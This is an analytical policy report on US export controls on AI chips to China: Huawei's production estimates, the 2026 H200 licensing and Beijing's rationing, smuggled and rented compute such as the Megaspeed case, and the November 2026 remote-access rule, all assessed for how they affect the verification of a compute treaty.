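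TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, says President Trump allowed H200 sales partly because US officials believed Huawei could make far more 910Cs, several million in 2026. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the memory supply. Each 910C needs 128 gigabytes of HBM, or eight of the 16-gigabyte stacks that Chinese firms stockpiled. All 13 million stacks would have been enough for about 1.6 million chips, and Huawei had used many of them by the end of 2025.

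The table converts the estimates to H100-equivalents. A B300 counts as nearly four H100s, a 910C as about 0.8 and a 950 as about 0.5.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output as given | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, low | 62,000 B300-equivalents | About 240,000 |
| IFP, high | 160,000 B300-equivalents | About 610,000 |
| McGuire, central case | 1 million chips | About 650,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 |
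| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips | About 1.3 million |
| US officials, reported by TrendForce | Several million 910Cs | More than 2 million |

Feith also said that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He cited McGuire, who compared the two companies' published plans from 2025 and found that the gap grew from about five times to 17 times in the second half of 2027. Epoch AI's figures are similar, at almost seven times now and about 17.5 times next year.

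Huawei said in September that it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That is three quarters earlier than it first planned, Ma (2026) reported in *China's chip push gains momentum* for the state-run Global Times. Epoch AI expects the 960 to be twice as fast as the 950 and about a ninth as fast as Nvidia's Rubin. If Huawei keeps to its new date, Nvidia's lead for much of 2027 may be closer to ninefold than 17-fold. But an early launch would not give Huawei any more memory, so it may not be able to make many of the new chips.

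All these sources agree that Huawei is far behind Nvidia. That gap matters most for the competition between the two countries, but a verifier needs to know how many chips there are, and that number can grow while Huawei's share of the total shrinks. In McGuire's high case, Huawei doubles its output from two million chips in 2026 to four million in 2027, while its computing power as a share of Nvidia's falls from 4% to 2%. The controls could work as Feith hopes and still leave inspectors with twice as many new Chinese chips to find.

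Market share can also mislead, because Huawei's share rises whenever Nvidia sells less in China, even if Huawei makes no more chips than before. CSIS cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026, and the Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast of 90%.

### What the controls added

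China wanted its own chips long before 2022, so it is hard to say how much of its progress the controls caused. Asia Society dates the drive for self-sufficiency to 2014 and argues that the controls only forced Chinese firms to accept worse products at a crucial time. It cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and produces about a third as many working chips. Feith adds that China came to lead or supply itself in solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and other industries without comparable US controls. These examples don't show whether being cut off makes China move faster.

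ITIF thinks the controls against Huawei backfired, but by its account Huawei expected US action as early as 2012 and invested heavily to prepare for it. The threat of controls was therefore affecting Huawei's decisions years before the controls arrived, which makes it difficult to find an earlier period to compare with. The effects of lifting the controls are also difficult to predict, since the threat would remain. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) expects H200 sales to make little difference to Beijing's plans.

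The effect of the controls is easiest to see in chipmaking equipment. CSIS reports that Chinese toolmakers had only 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened, despite state support since 2014. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Most of the gain was probably in equipment for older kinds of chip, and Beijing was also pressing factories to buy Chinese, so the controls explain only part of the increase. But new toolmakers need factories willing to try their machines, and the controls made factories more willing. Equipment controls therefore limit China's chip production now but also help build an industry that could later get around them.

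Huawei is also working in areas the controls mostly leave open. It plans to stack layers of circuits on top of each other because it can't print finer ones, and China can still import most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Epoch AI does not expect the technique to reach Huawei's AI chips until 2030.

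Economists have tried to measure such effects by studying earlier US controls. In 2006 BIS proposed restricting 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses, but it dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares changes after 2007 in Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with changes in firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

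The firms that lost access increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Their imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so they did not simply buy elsewhere. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods responded even more strongly. Their related patent applications rose by 361%, while their other patents did not rise significantly. The 361% rise was probably from a low base, because the chance that a supplier applied for any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

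Studies of the Entity List, on which BIS names firms that can receive most US goods only under licence, are less encouraging for the firms themselves. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, compared Chinese firms on the list with similar firms not on it and found that listing cut patent applications by 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality. The drop occurred only among firms that had worked with American inventors. Listing also slightly reduced patenting by Chinese firms in fields that used the listed firms' technology, but slightly increased it in fields that supplied them.

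*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and found that being listed under the controls reduced firms' revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%. Listing did not significantly affect solvency, so the firms mostly shrank without closing. These losses may be overstated, because the data cannot show whether listed firms moved business into new companies.

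Another study, *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that listing increased the research intensity of Chinese manufacturers by 16.58% the following year, partly because of government subsidies. If research intensity here means research spending as a share of sales, as it usually does, falling sales could produce the same increase without any extra research spending.

Together, the results suggest that controls can hurt the firm they target while helping its Chinese suppliers. Huawei's suppliers include SMIC and CXMT and, further up the supply chain, the toolmakers whose market share has grown so fast. This supports the worry about substitution, but the substitution would be delayed, since a new patent can take years to become a working machine and many never do. None of these studies isolates the effect of the 2022 AI chip controls or measures how many chips China makes.

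### When most of China's computing power will be its own

By a rough calculation, foreign-designed chips provided about two-thirds of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, which gives some idea of how long most AI chips there will remain foreign-designed. The calculation assumes that Chinese designs made up half of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts for that date, since Huawei had just become the main source. Epoch AI's count leaves out smuggled chips, so the calculation adds 660,000 H100-equivalents, a central estimate cited by Feith, all of them foreign-designed.

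The table adds Huawei's output for 2026, using Epoch AI's breakdown. It assumes that every Huawei chip made before 2026 contained foreign dies or memory, as the teardowns suggest, and that the 950s without foreign HBM are entirely Chinese-made.

| H100-equivalents in China | End of 2025 | Added by Huawei in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-designed | 1.22 million | None |
| Chinese-designed, with foreign dies or memory | 560,000 | 380,000 |
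| Chinese-designed and Chinese-made | Almost none | 500,000 |

By the end of 2026, Chinese-designed chips would reach 1.44 million H100-equivalents and overtake foreign-designed ones, unless China had imported or smuggled in more than 220,000 H100-equivalents of foreign chips during the year. It may well have done so, in which case Chinese designs would overtake foreign ones in 2027. Large H200 sales would delay this much longer. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so the three million H200s that McGuire considers would match three years of Huawei's output at the rate Epoch AI expects for 2028. Output from other Chinese chip designers would bring the date forward. The starting point is also uncertain. ChinaTalk puts China's total between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100-equivalents, though that includes chips Chinese firms rent abroad.

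For verification, it matters more where the parts were made. On the same assumptions, about four-fifths of the computing power in China at the end of 2026 would still come from chips with foreign dies or memory, which therefore have some record abroad. Epoch AI expects Huawei's production with Chinese HBM to reach about one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. If that production grows steadily until then, chips made entirely in China would provide most of the country's computing power around the end of 2028, or later if China keeps importing Nvidia's chips.

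The Chinese-made fifth would already be a problem, because a 10% error in counting 500,000 H100-equivalents would leave 50,000 uncounted, enough to reach a treaty limit of 10^27 operations in under eight months. Outsiders' counts may be off by much more than 10%, since published estimates of the share of Huawei's dies that work ranged from 5% to 20% in 2025.

The problem could grow quickly after 2028. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone, several times China's total AI computing power today.

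## The H200 sales of 2026

If bans on finished chips push Chinese firms towards Huawei, selling them Nvidia chips should win some of those firms back. The United States began to test this in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, which had been the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, and few had reached the mainland, mainly because the Chinese government would not let them in.

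### The January rule

The US government had already reversed its policy on a weaker chip, the H20, banning its sale to China in April 2025 and lifting the ban that July. Beijing then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the H20, partly because it feared a hidden "backdoor". *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip these firms could legally buy.

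The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been reviewing applications to sell such chips under a "presumption of denial", which meant it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, moved some of these chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

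The rule also sets conditions for each sale:

- The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The chips cannot go to military users or other prohibited buyers.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
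- An independent American laboratory must check the performance of every shipment before it leaves the United States, though it may test only a sample of the chips.

BIS still presumes it will deny license applications for chips shipped to China from any country other than the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for Chinese customers have to pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them.

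Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's announcement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tang and Tran think the long-term goal is for Chinese firms to keep using American-designed chips.

### Beijing's limits

By May, the US government had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200, but none had received any of the chips. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that month that the company had earned nothing from the H200 in China and that she did not know whether the Chinese government would allow imports.

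Beijing relented slightly in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they needed and why, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). The total might be less than 200,000, while a single large data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A week later, Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). He was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

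The first sizeable deliveries came in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had to approve every purchase. Regulators wanted firms to keep most of their H200s off the mainland and pointed the firms to Hong Kong.

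Firms could use the chips in Hong Kong, but now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* says the city lacked the data centres to house large numbers of them and its power supply was in doubt. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If H200s need as much power as H100s, running them all would take at least 750 megawatts, not counting cooling.

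On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's chair, Harvey Jones, saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". His remark could refer to pressure from Washington, Beijing or both.

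Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the reason was "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" as they try to build their own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Chinese firms wanted the chips and could not get permission to import them in volume. At the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

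### Licensed, ordered and delivered

The best figures on licences come from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the 50% cap would allow just under a million H200s, so the department had approved nearly as many chips as the rule was expected to allow.

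The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all of which the Pentagon lists as having links to the Chinese military, account for 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, the former US official whose estimates of Huawei's output appear above, called this share "astonishing". EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) says the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", although McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China".

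Orders are harder to count. Exporters applied to ship more than 3.4 million chips in the same six months, but an application does not prove that a customer had committed to buy. In August, Nvidia reportedly held about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, which indicates what it expected to sell. Neither number is enough to confirm or refute Bessent's remark about orders.

Nvidia's accounts show that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, the H100 price that Baker and colleagues use. This rough estimate of deliveries fits reports that "several" large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, though some of the chips Nvidia sold may still have been in Hong Kong.

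Those sales can't have included most of the Hong Kong stock, because 600,000 chips at the same price would have brought in $18 billion. Much of that stock may be the inventory that Nvidia was holding in August. The table lists the figures separately.

| Stage | Number of chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters applied to ship | More than 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD chips, December 2025 to May 2026 |
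| Washington licensed | 879,000 | The same chips and months |
| Firms ordered | No firm count | Applications and Nvidia's stock give only indirect evidence |
| Beijing considered admitting | Possibly under 200,000 | H200s, as reported in July |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | H200s, as reported in November |
| Nvidia sold | About 80,000 | Estimated from revenue, late July to late October |
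| Reached the mainland | About 10,000 for each of several firms | H200s, as reported from August to November |

### Why Beijing rations a chip its firms want

Chinese officials feared that large imports of American chips would set back their own chip industry. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing sometimes let firms import foreign chips only if they also bought Chinese ones, in a 70:30 ratio. If the 70 refers to Chinese chips and the ratio applies to numbers of chips, a firm importing 10,000 H200s would have to buy more than 23,000 chips from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

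The July permissions followed similar reasoning. Officials would allow H200s for training AI models but wanted firms to favour Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). Chinese chips are weakest at training, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train a model on Huawei's, so importing H200s for training takes few customers from Chinese chipmakers. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who call the policy a "middle-ground solution" that eases the shortage while Chinese firms develop better chips.

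Beijing also said that American chips could be a cybersecurity risk. This argument helps Chinese chipmakers, so it is hard to tell how much of Beijing's caution comes from fear of spying, but the conditions in the January rule could have added to that fear. Tang and Tran point out that requirements to identify customers raise counterintelligence concerns in the buying country, even when the seller means them only to prevent misuse.

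Beijing also had good reason to doubt that the supply would last. Washington had banned and then unbanned the H20 within a few months, and the January rule left every H200 sale to BIS's discretion. A firm that built its software around Nvidia's chips would face a costly change if the supply stopped again. Whatever its cause, Nvidia's halt in November, about four months after the first shipments, showed that the concern was justified.

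But Beijing relaxed its restrictions when AI companies ran short of computing power. Feng cites Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, who said domestic chips were unlikely to fill China's computing gap in the near term. Because Beijing's policy responds to need, Beijing may admit fewer foreign chips as Chinese ones improve.

### Whether selling slowed substitution

Tang and Tran concluded in February that the sales did "not appear to be altering China's push" for its own chips. They wrote a few weeks after the rule took effect and months before any H200s arrived, so they were judging Beijing's policy rather than the effect of the chips. Later events support their conclusion. Measured in H100-equivalents, Nvidia's estimated sales of 80,000 H200s are less than a tenth of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year. Beijing also reserved its July approvals for work that Huawei's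 chips do badly.

*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in China, argues that a complete cutoff could speed up other countries' efforts to replace American chips. Limiting the number and power of the chips sold could instead keep competitors in a "long-term follower position", at less cost to the United States. The paper describes this as part of the balance the Trump administration is trying to strike.

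The Fudan argument depends on Washington controlling how many chips China gets, but in 2026 Beijing controlled the number, and Nvidia sold about a tenth as many chips as Washington had licensed. China could import enough H200s to train better models while leaving most of its market to domestic firms. Tang and Tran describe such imports as a "temporary bridge". On that view, rationed sales may even help China replace foreign chips with its own, because they relieve a shortage that might otherwise force Beijing to open the market further.

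Sales on the scale Washington approved might have had more effect. All 879,000 chips would have roughly matched Huawei's expected output for the year, and many firms might have used them for inference as well as training. Because memory still limited Huawei's output, any harm to its business would probably have come later, through lower investment. The Fudan paper also cites Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who warned that the new policy could greatly increase a rival's stock of computing power. Large sales might slow substitution only by giving up much of the competitive advantage the controls were meant to protect.

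The 2026 sales cannot show what would have happened if the United States had never imposed the controls. They followed three years in which Chinese firms could buy only weaker Nvidia chips, and sometimes not even those. By then firms had begun adapting their software to Huawei's chips, and Beijing had learned that Washington could cut off the supply. China may have refused H200s because it would always have insisted on its own chips, or because the controls made it distrust American supply, and the refusal fits both explanations equally well.

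Chinese firms' preference for foreign chips before 2022 offers some support for the second view, though Chinese AI chips were much worse at the time. The H200 episode was also too short to affect investment much, because new chip factories take years to build.

The episode shows that lifting a ban does not quickly undo its effects. Washington can impose a ban alone, but sales also need Beijing's consent, and Beijing had less reason to give it after the bans than before.

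ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The cards are weaker than the H200 and comply with the export rules. The orders suggest that Chinese firms still want a great deal of American hardware. If Beijing lets the cards in, they could compete with Chinese chips far more than the H200s did.

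### What Washington learned about the chips

Through the licences, the US government could learn the buyer, the number and type of chips, and the remote users for each sale. It does not get this information about smuggled chips or Huawei's chips. In July, Kessler gave Congress a confidential list of applications and their status. When the House committee published its figures, its chair, Brian Mast, called them the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the 2018 export control law. Inspectors under a later agreement could use the licence records as a starting list of chip owners.

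The quality of that list depends on how carefully BIS checked the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Routing the chips through the United States also made it possible to record every chip's serial number, but the laboratory's job was to confirm performance, which required only a sample.

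The records contain less about what happened after export. Tang and Tran think it would be very hard to verify how Chinese buyers use the chips, because firms can move them after import or hide the real user behind a shell company. BIS presumes denial for transfers within China, but that rule gives it no way to detect them. Nvidia's location software appears to work only on Blackwell chips, so it would not help with the H200.

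Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had moved through intermediaries and indirect routes, without saying how many. The stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is a larger concern for a future verifier. If all of them ran together at half their peak speed, they would reach a treaty limit of 10^27 operations in under three weeks. Chips in storage use no power, so satellite searches for busy data centres would miss them. The US government may know where they are from licences and Nvidia's records, but the public figure comes from two anonymous sources.

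Even perfect records of Nvidia's H200 sales would cover only a small part of China's computing power. Under the previous section's assumptions, China would have about 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 without the H200s, so 80,000 H200s would make up about 3% of the total. If all 879,000 licensed chips had arrived, they would have made up about a quarter. Beijing's limits therefore reduced both US sales and the information the United States could have had about China's computing power.

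Stricter reporting conditions could have produced better records, but they might also have led China to buy fewer chips. Tang and Tran warn that each extra layer of monitoring can shorten how long American firms have influence over China's AI industry. A Chinese firm buying H200s had to tell a US agency who would use its data centre remotely, and it could avoid that by buying from Huawei.

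## Smuggled chips, rented chips and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can avoid American questions about its computing power by buying chips from Huawei, buying smuggled Nvidia chips, or renting Nvidia chips in a data centre outside China. Smuggling and renting can hide how much computing power Chinese companies have without adding to the number of Chinese-made chips. The controls could therefore make an agreement harder to verify even if they did not increase Huawei's sales.

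### Smuggled chips

Scher and colleagues estimated that 100,000 to a million H100s had been smuggled into China by late 2025, and Feith cites a figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents. Both are cumulative totals. Spread evenly over the period since the first controls in October 2022, 660,000 would be about 200,000 a year, but fewer chips were probably smuggled at first, when Nvidia had only just begun selling the H100.

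Individual cases account for little of the estimated 660,000 smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, the case involved about 7,300 chips, and it would take about 90 cases of that size to reach the estimate. Either most smuggling has gone undetected or the estimate is too high.

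An agreement that counts chips would begin with each government declaring what it has, and smuggled chips would be the hardest to declare. Their owners, unlike owners of Huawei chips, would have to admit to holding goods exported in breach of American law. They could then lose future supplies and expose the people who brought the chips in. Beijing would also have to endorse the declaration.

Sales records for smuggled chips are also misleading. They list a chip's first buyer, perhaps a company in Malaysia, so inspectors would look for it in the wrong country. The United States could offer an amnesty for chips that owners declare by a certain date. But it would be forgiving offences that its prosecutors are pursuing, and owners would have to believe that the amnesty would last.

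Smuggled chips are still easier to account for than Huawei's, because Nvidia's total sales give a rough idea of how many are missing. Some also leave records on the buyer's side, such as those Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. A large cluster also needs the same power and cooling however its owner got the chips.

### Why Chinese firms could rent what they could not buy

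Until November 2026, renting chips remotely was legal. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an opinion that BIS issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. BIS held that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export because no hardware or software changed hands.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The end of the AI Diffusion Framework left some doubt about this requirement, but BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 removed that doubt, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's Singapore office could therefore rent an H100 from another business in Singapore but could not buy one without a licence.

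Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, grew because of this distinction. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* says the company built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies.

The US government seems to have known little about the size of this market. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS was still mapping the rentals in August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them. *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the agency did not quantify the computing involved when it announced its rule that November.

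### What investigators could see at Megaspeed

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after spotting possible chip diversion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the official timeline. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

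Investigators had two advantages that they would lack in mainland China. An American supplier held the sales records and had to answer questions about them, and Singapore cooperated. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that local law enforcement officials joined the visit. Together, the sales records and the visit could establish how many chips Megaspeed had bought and what was in its racks that day.

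They could not show where the chips had been the day before or who had used them. Nobody had to report which Chinese companies were renting Megaspeed's chips or what they ran on them. Even the number of chips seems to have remained unsettled. In November 2026, 17 months after the visit, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The company says it takes export control laws seriously.

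The investigation was also slow. At least four months passed between its opening and the request for Nvidia's records. The draft treaty would give governments about the same amount of time to locate all their large clusters.

The delay may have had more to do with the investigators than with their methods. TechSpot reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said Commerce stood in the way of action on Megaspeed for months. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. The Justice Department has not accused Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing. If officials did hold back, the United States might have been able to see more than the little it saw in the Megaspeed case.

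### What the rule requires

The case became a national scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Within days the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule the government had been preparing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, with 60 days for public comment.

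The rule's main duties are these:

- An exporter needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any overseas data centre that it knows will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries.
- A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips for another purpose.
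- Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- Anyone shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence, whoever the customer is. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.
- Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must find out who owns or controls their customers.

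BIS will consider applications case by case. It chose the five countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will go elsewhere, and it can add more countries. It also threatens to impose import restrictions on governments that tolerate evasion and to tighten controls on their own chip purchases.

A data centre needs no licence for computing that Chinese companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) says this exemption too depends on reporting. The same chips can often train other kinds of model, so someone would have to check that the declared use is the real one, which a sales record can't show. A treaty that allowed chips to be used for some purposes but not others would raise the same problem.

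The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC. Factories outside China must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips, and the rule gives them fewer ways to rebut this when the designer is Chinese. BIS says this gives the US government "critical oversight" of such orders. If designers switched to SMIC, their production records would be beyond the US government's reach.

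The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). McGuire called that unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted. BIS now has to process the licences and collect the reports, so its enthusiasm will affect the quality of the records.

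### The size of the cap

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s, or roughly 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The table compares that with other clusters. The last two columns assume the chips run together at half their peak speed. The last row counts each Blackwell chip as a single H100, which understates the chip's performance.

| Cluster | Size compared with the cap | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
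|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, which the draft treaty would leave unmonitored | About 1/47 | 2 years | About 2,000 years |
| 760 H100s, the new cap | 1 | 15 days | 42 years |
| 10,000 H100s, about the smallest site satellites reliably find | 13 times | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 400,000 Blackwell chips, a large data centre in 2026 | More than 500 times | Under an hour | Under a month |

The cap is tight as a tool for competing with China, because no Chinese company can train a frontier model on 760 H100s. But a Chinese company could still use them to match DeepSeek-V3's training run in about six and a half weeks, without anyone applying for a licence.

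The cap applies to each data centre, or to each group of "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A Chinese company could apparently rent just under the cap from several unconnected operators. The sites would arguably become linked if the company joined them to train one model, but probably not if it used them separately to answer users' questions.

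The law firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers. Separation could make Chinese use easier to identify within a company's accounts, but it could also encourage small sites, which are harder for satellites to detect. For example, 760 H100s draw only about one megawatt before cooling, a tenth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect.

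### Where the customers may go

Rented chips have advantages for a verifier. The operator knows who is paying, how many chips the customer rents and for how many hours. It may not know what the customer is running, but the host government can question the operator, and Washington has influence over both because the operator wants more American chips. Inspectors could visit without Beijing's consent. If China broke an agreement, the operator could cut off Chinese companies' access to the chips, which nobody outside China can do when the chips are in a Chinese data centre.

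The new rule gives operators reason to turn Chinese customers away. Nvidia has told its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Some operators will probably decide that a licence is not worth the trouble. The Chinese customers they drop will still need computing power. Their remaining choices include smuggled Nvidia chips, Huawei's chips and small data centres under the cap, all of which are harder to observe than a large commercial site in Singapore.

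Chinese demand for rented chips was strong just before the rule. Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), one large cloud provider had discussed locking in capacity, and smaller AI companies were looking at Southeast Asia. The rush shows that these firms preferred renting while it was legal, but not what they will do instead.

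The rule covers overseas data centres, so some Chinese companies might rent in the United States instead, where the government can most easily demand records. That option may not last, because the EconoTimes report mentions a Senate letter of 12 November that urged Commerce to deal with the US-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies as well.

The rule will probably deprive a future verifier of little information, because no one seems to have been learning much from the rentals. For years BIS treated them as outside its authority, and it was still mapping them in August. Epoch AI's count of chip owners leaves them out. Even though Megaspeed operated in a country friendly to the United States, with American chips, investigators had to reconstruct its business afterwards.

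The rule also creates new records, because an operator that wants to keep a large Chinese customer must now identify that customer to BIS. But BIS can keep these records current only if it grants licences. If it refuses nearly all of them, it will learn who was renting large clusters in the winter of 2026–27 and then lose track of them. If it approves many, it will have a current list, but Chinese companies will keep the computing power that the rule was meant to deny them. If the rule had required operators to report Chinese customers without imposing a cap, BIS would have received the same information and the customers would have had less reason to leave.

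The first useful evidence will come after the February deadline. Many applications from Southeast Asia would suggest that the rentals are becoming easier to see. If few arrive and Chinese companies do not seem short of computing power, the customers have probably gone elsewhere.

### Who would hold the records

BIS will hold the licence applications and the reports that the exemptions require. Exporters, data centres and chip factories will hold the information they collect about who owns their customers. Host governments may also have records. Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for American AI chips that leave or pass through the country. Singapore is discussing the scope of the new rule with Washington.

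A treaty body would have no automatic right to any of this. Even Congress received the list of H200 applications in confidence. The United States would have to agree to share the records, and companies would object to rivals and foreign officials reading about their customers.

China would also have reason to doubt a list that an American agency compiled about Chinese companies. Beijing has already called the controls "economic coercion", according to the same EconoTimes report. Malaysian or Singaporean records could help, because neither side controls them and inspectors could compare them with BIS's.

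The reports on American companies might interest Beijing more. To use their exemption in the five countries, exporters have to report on shipments to data centres that American companies own. China would want to check these sites under an agreement that bound both sides, but for now only Washington will have the reports. Sharing them would reveal some American commercial secrets but would give China a starting list of American chips in those countries.

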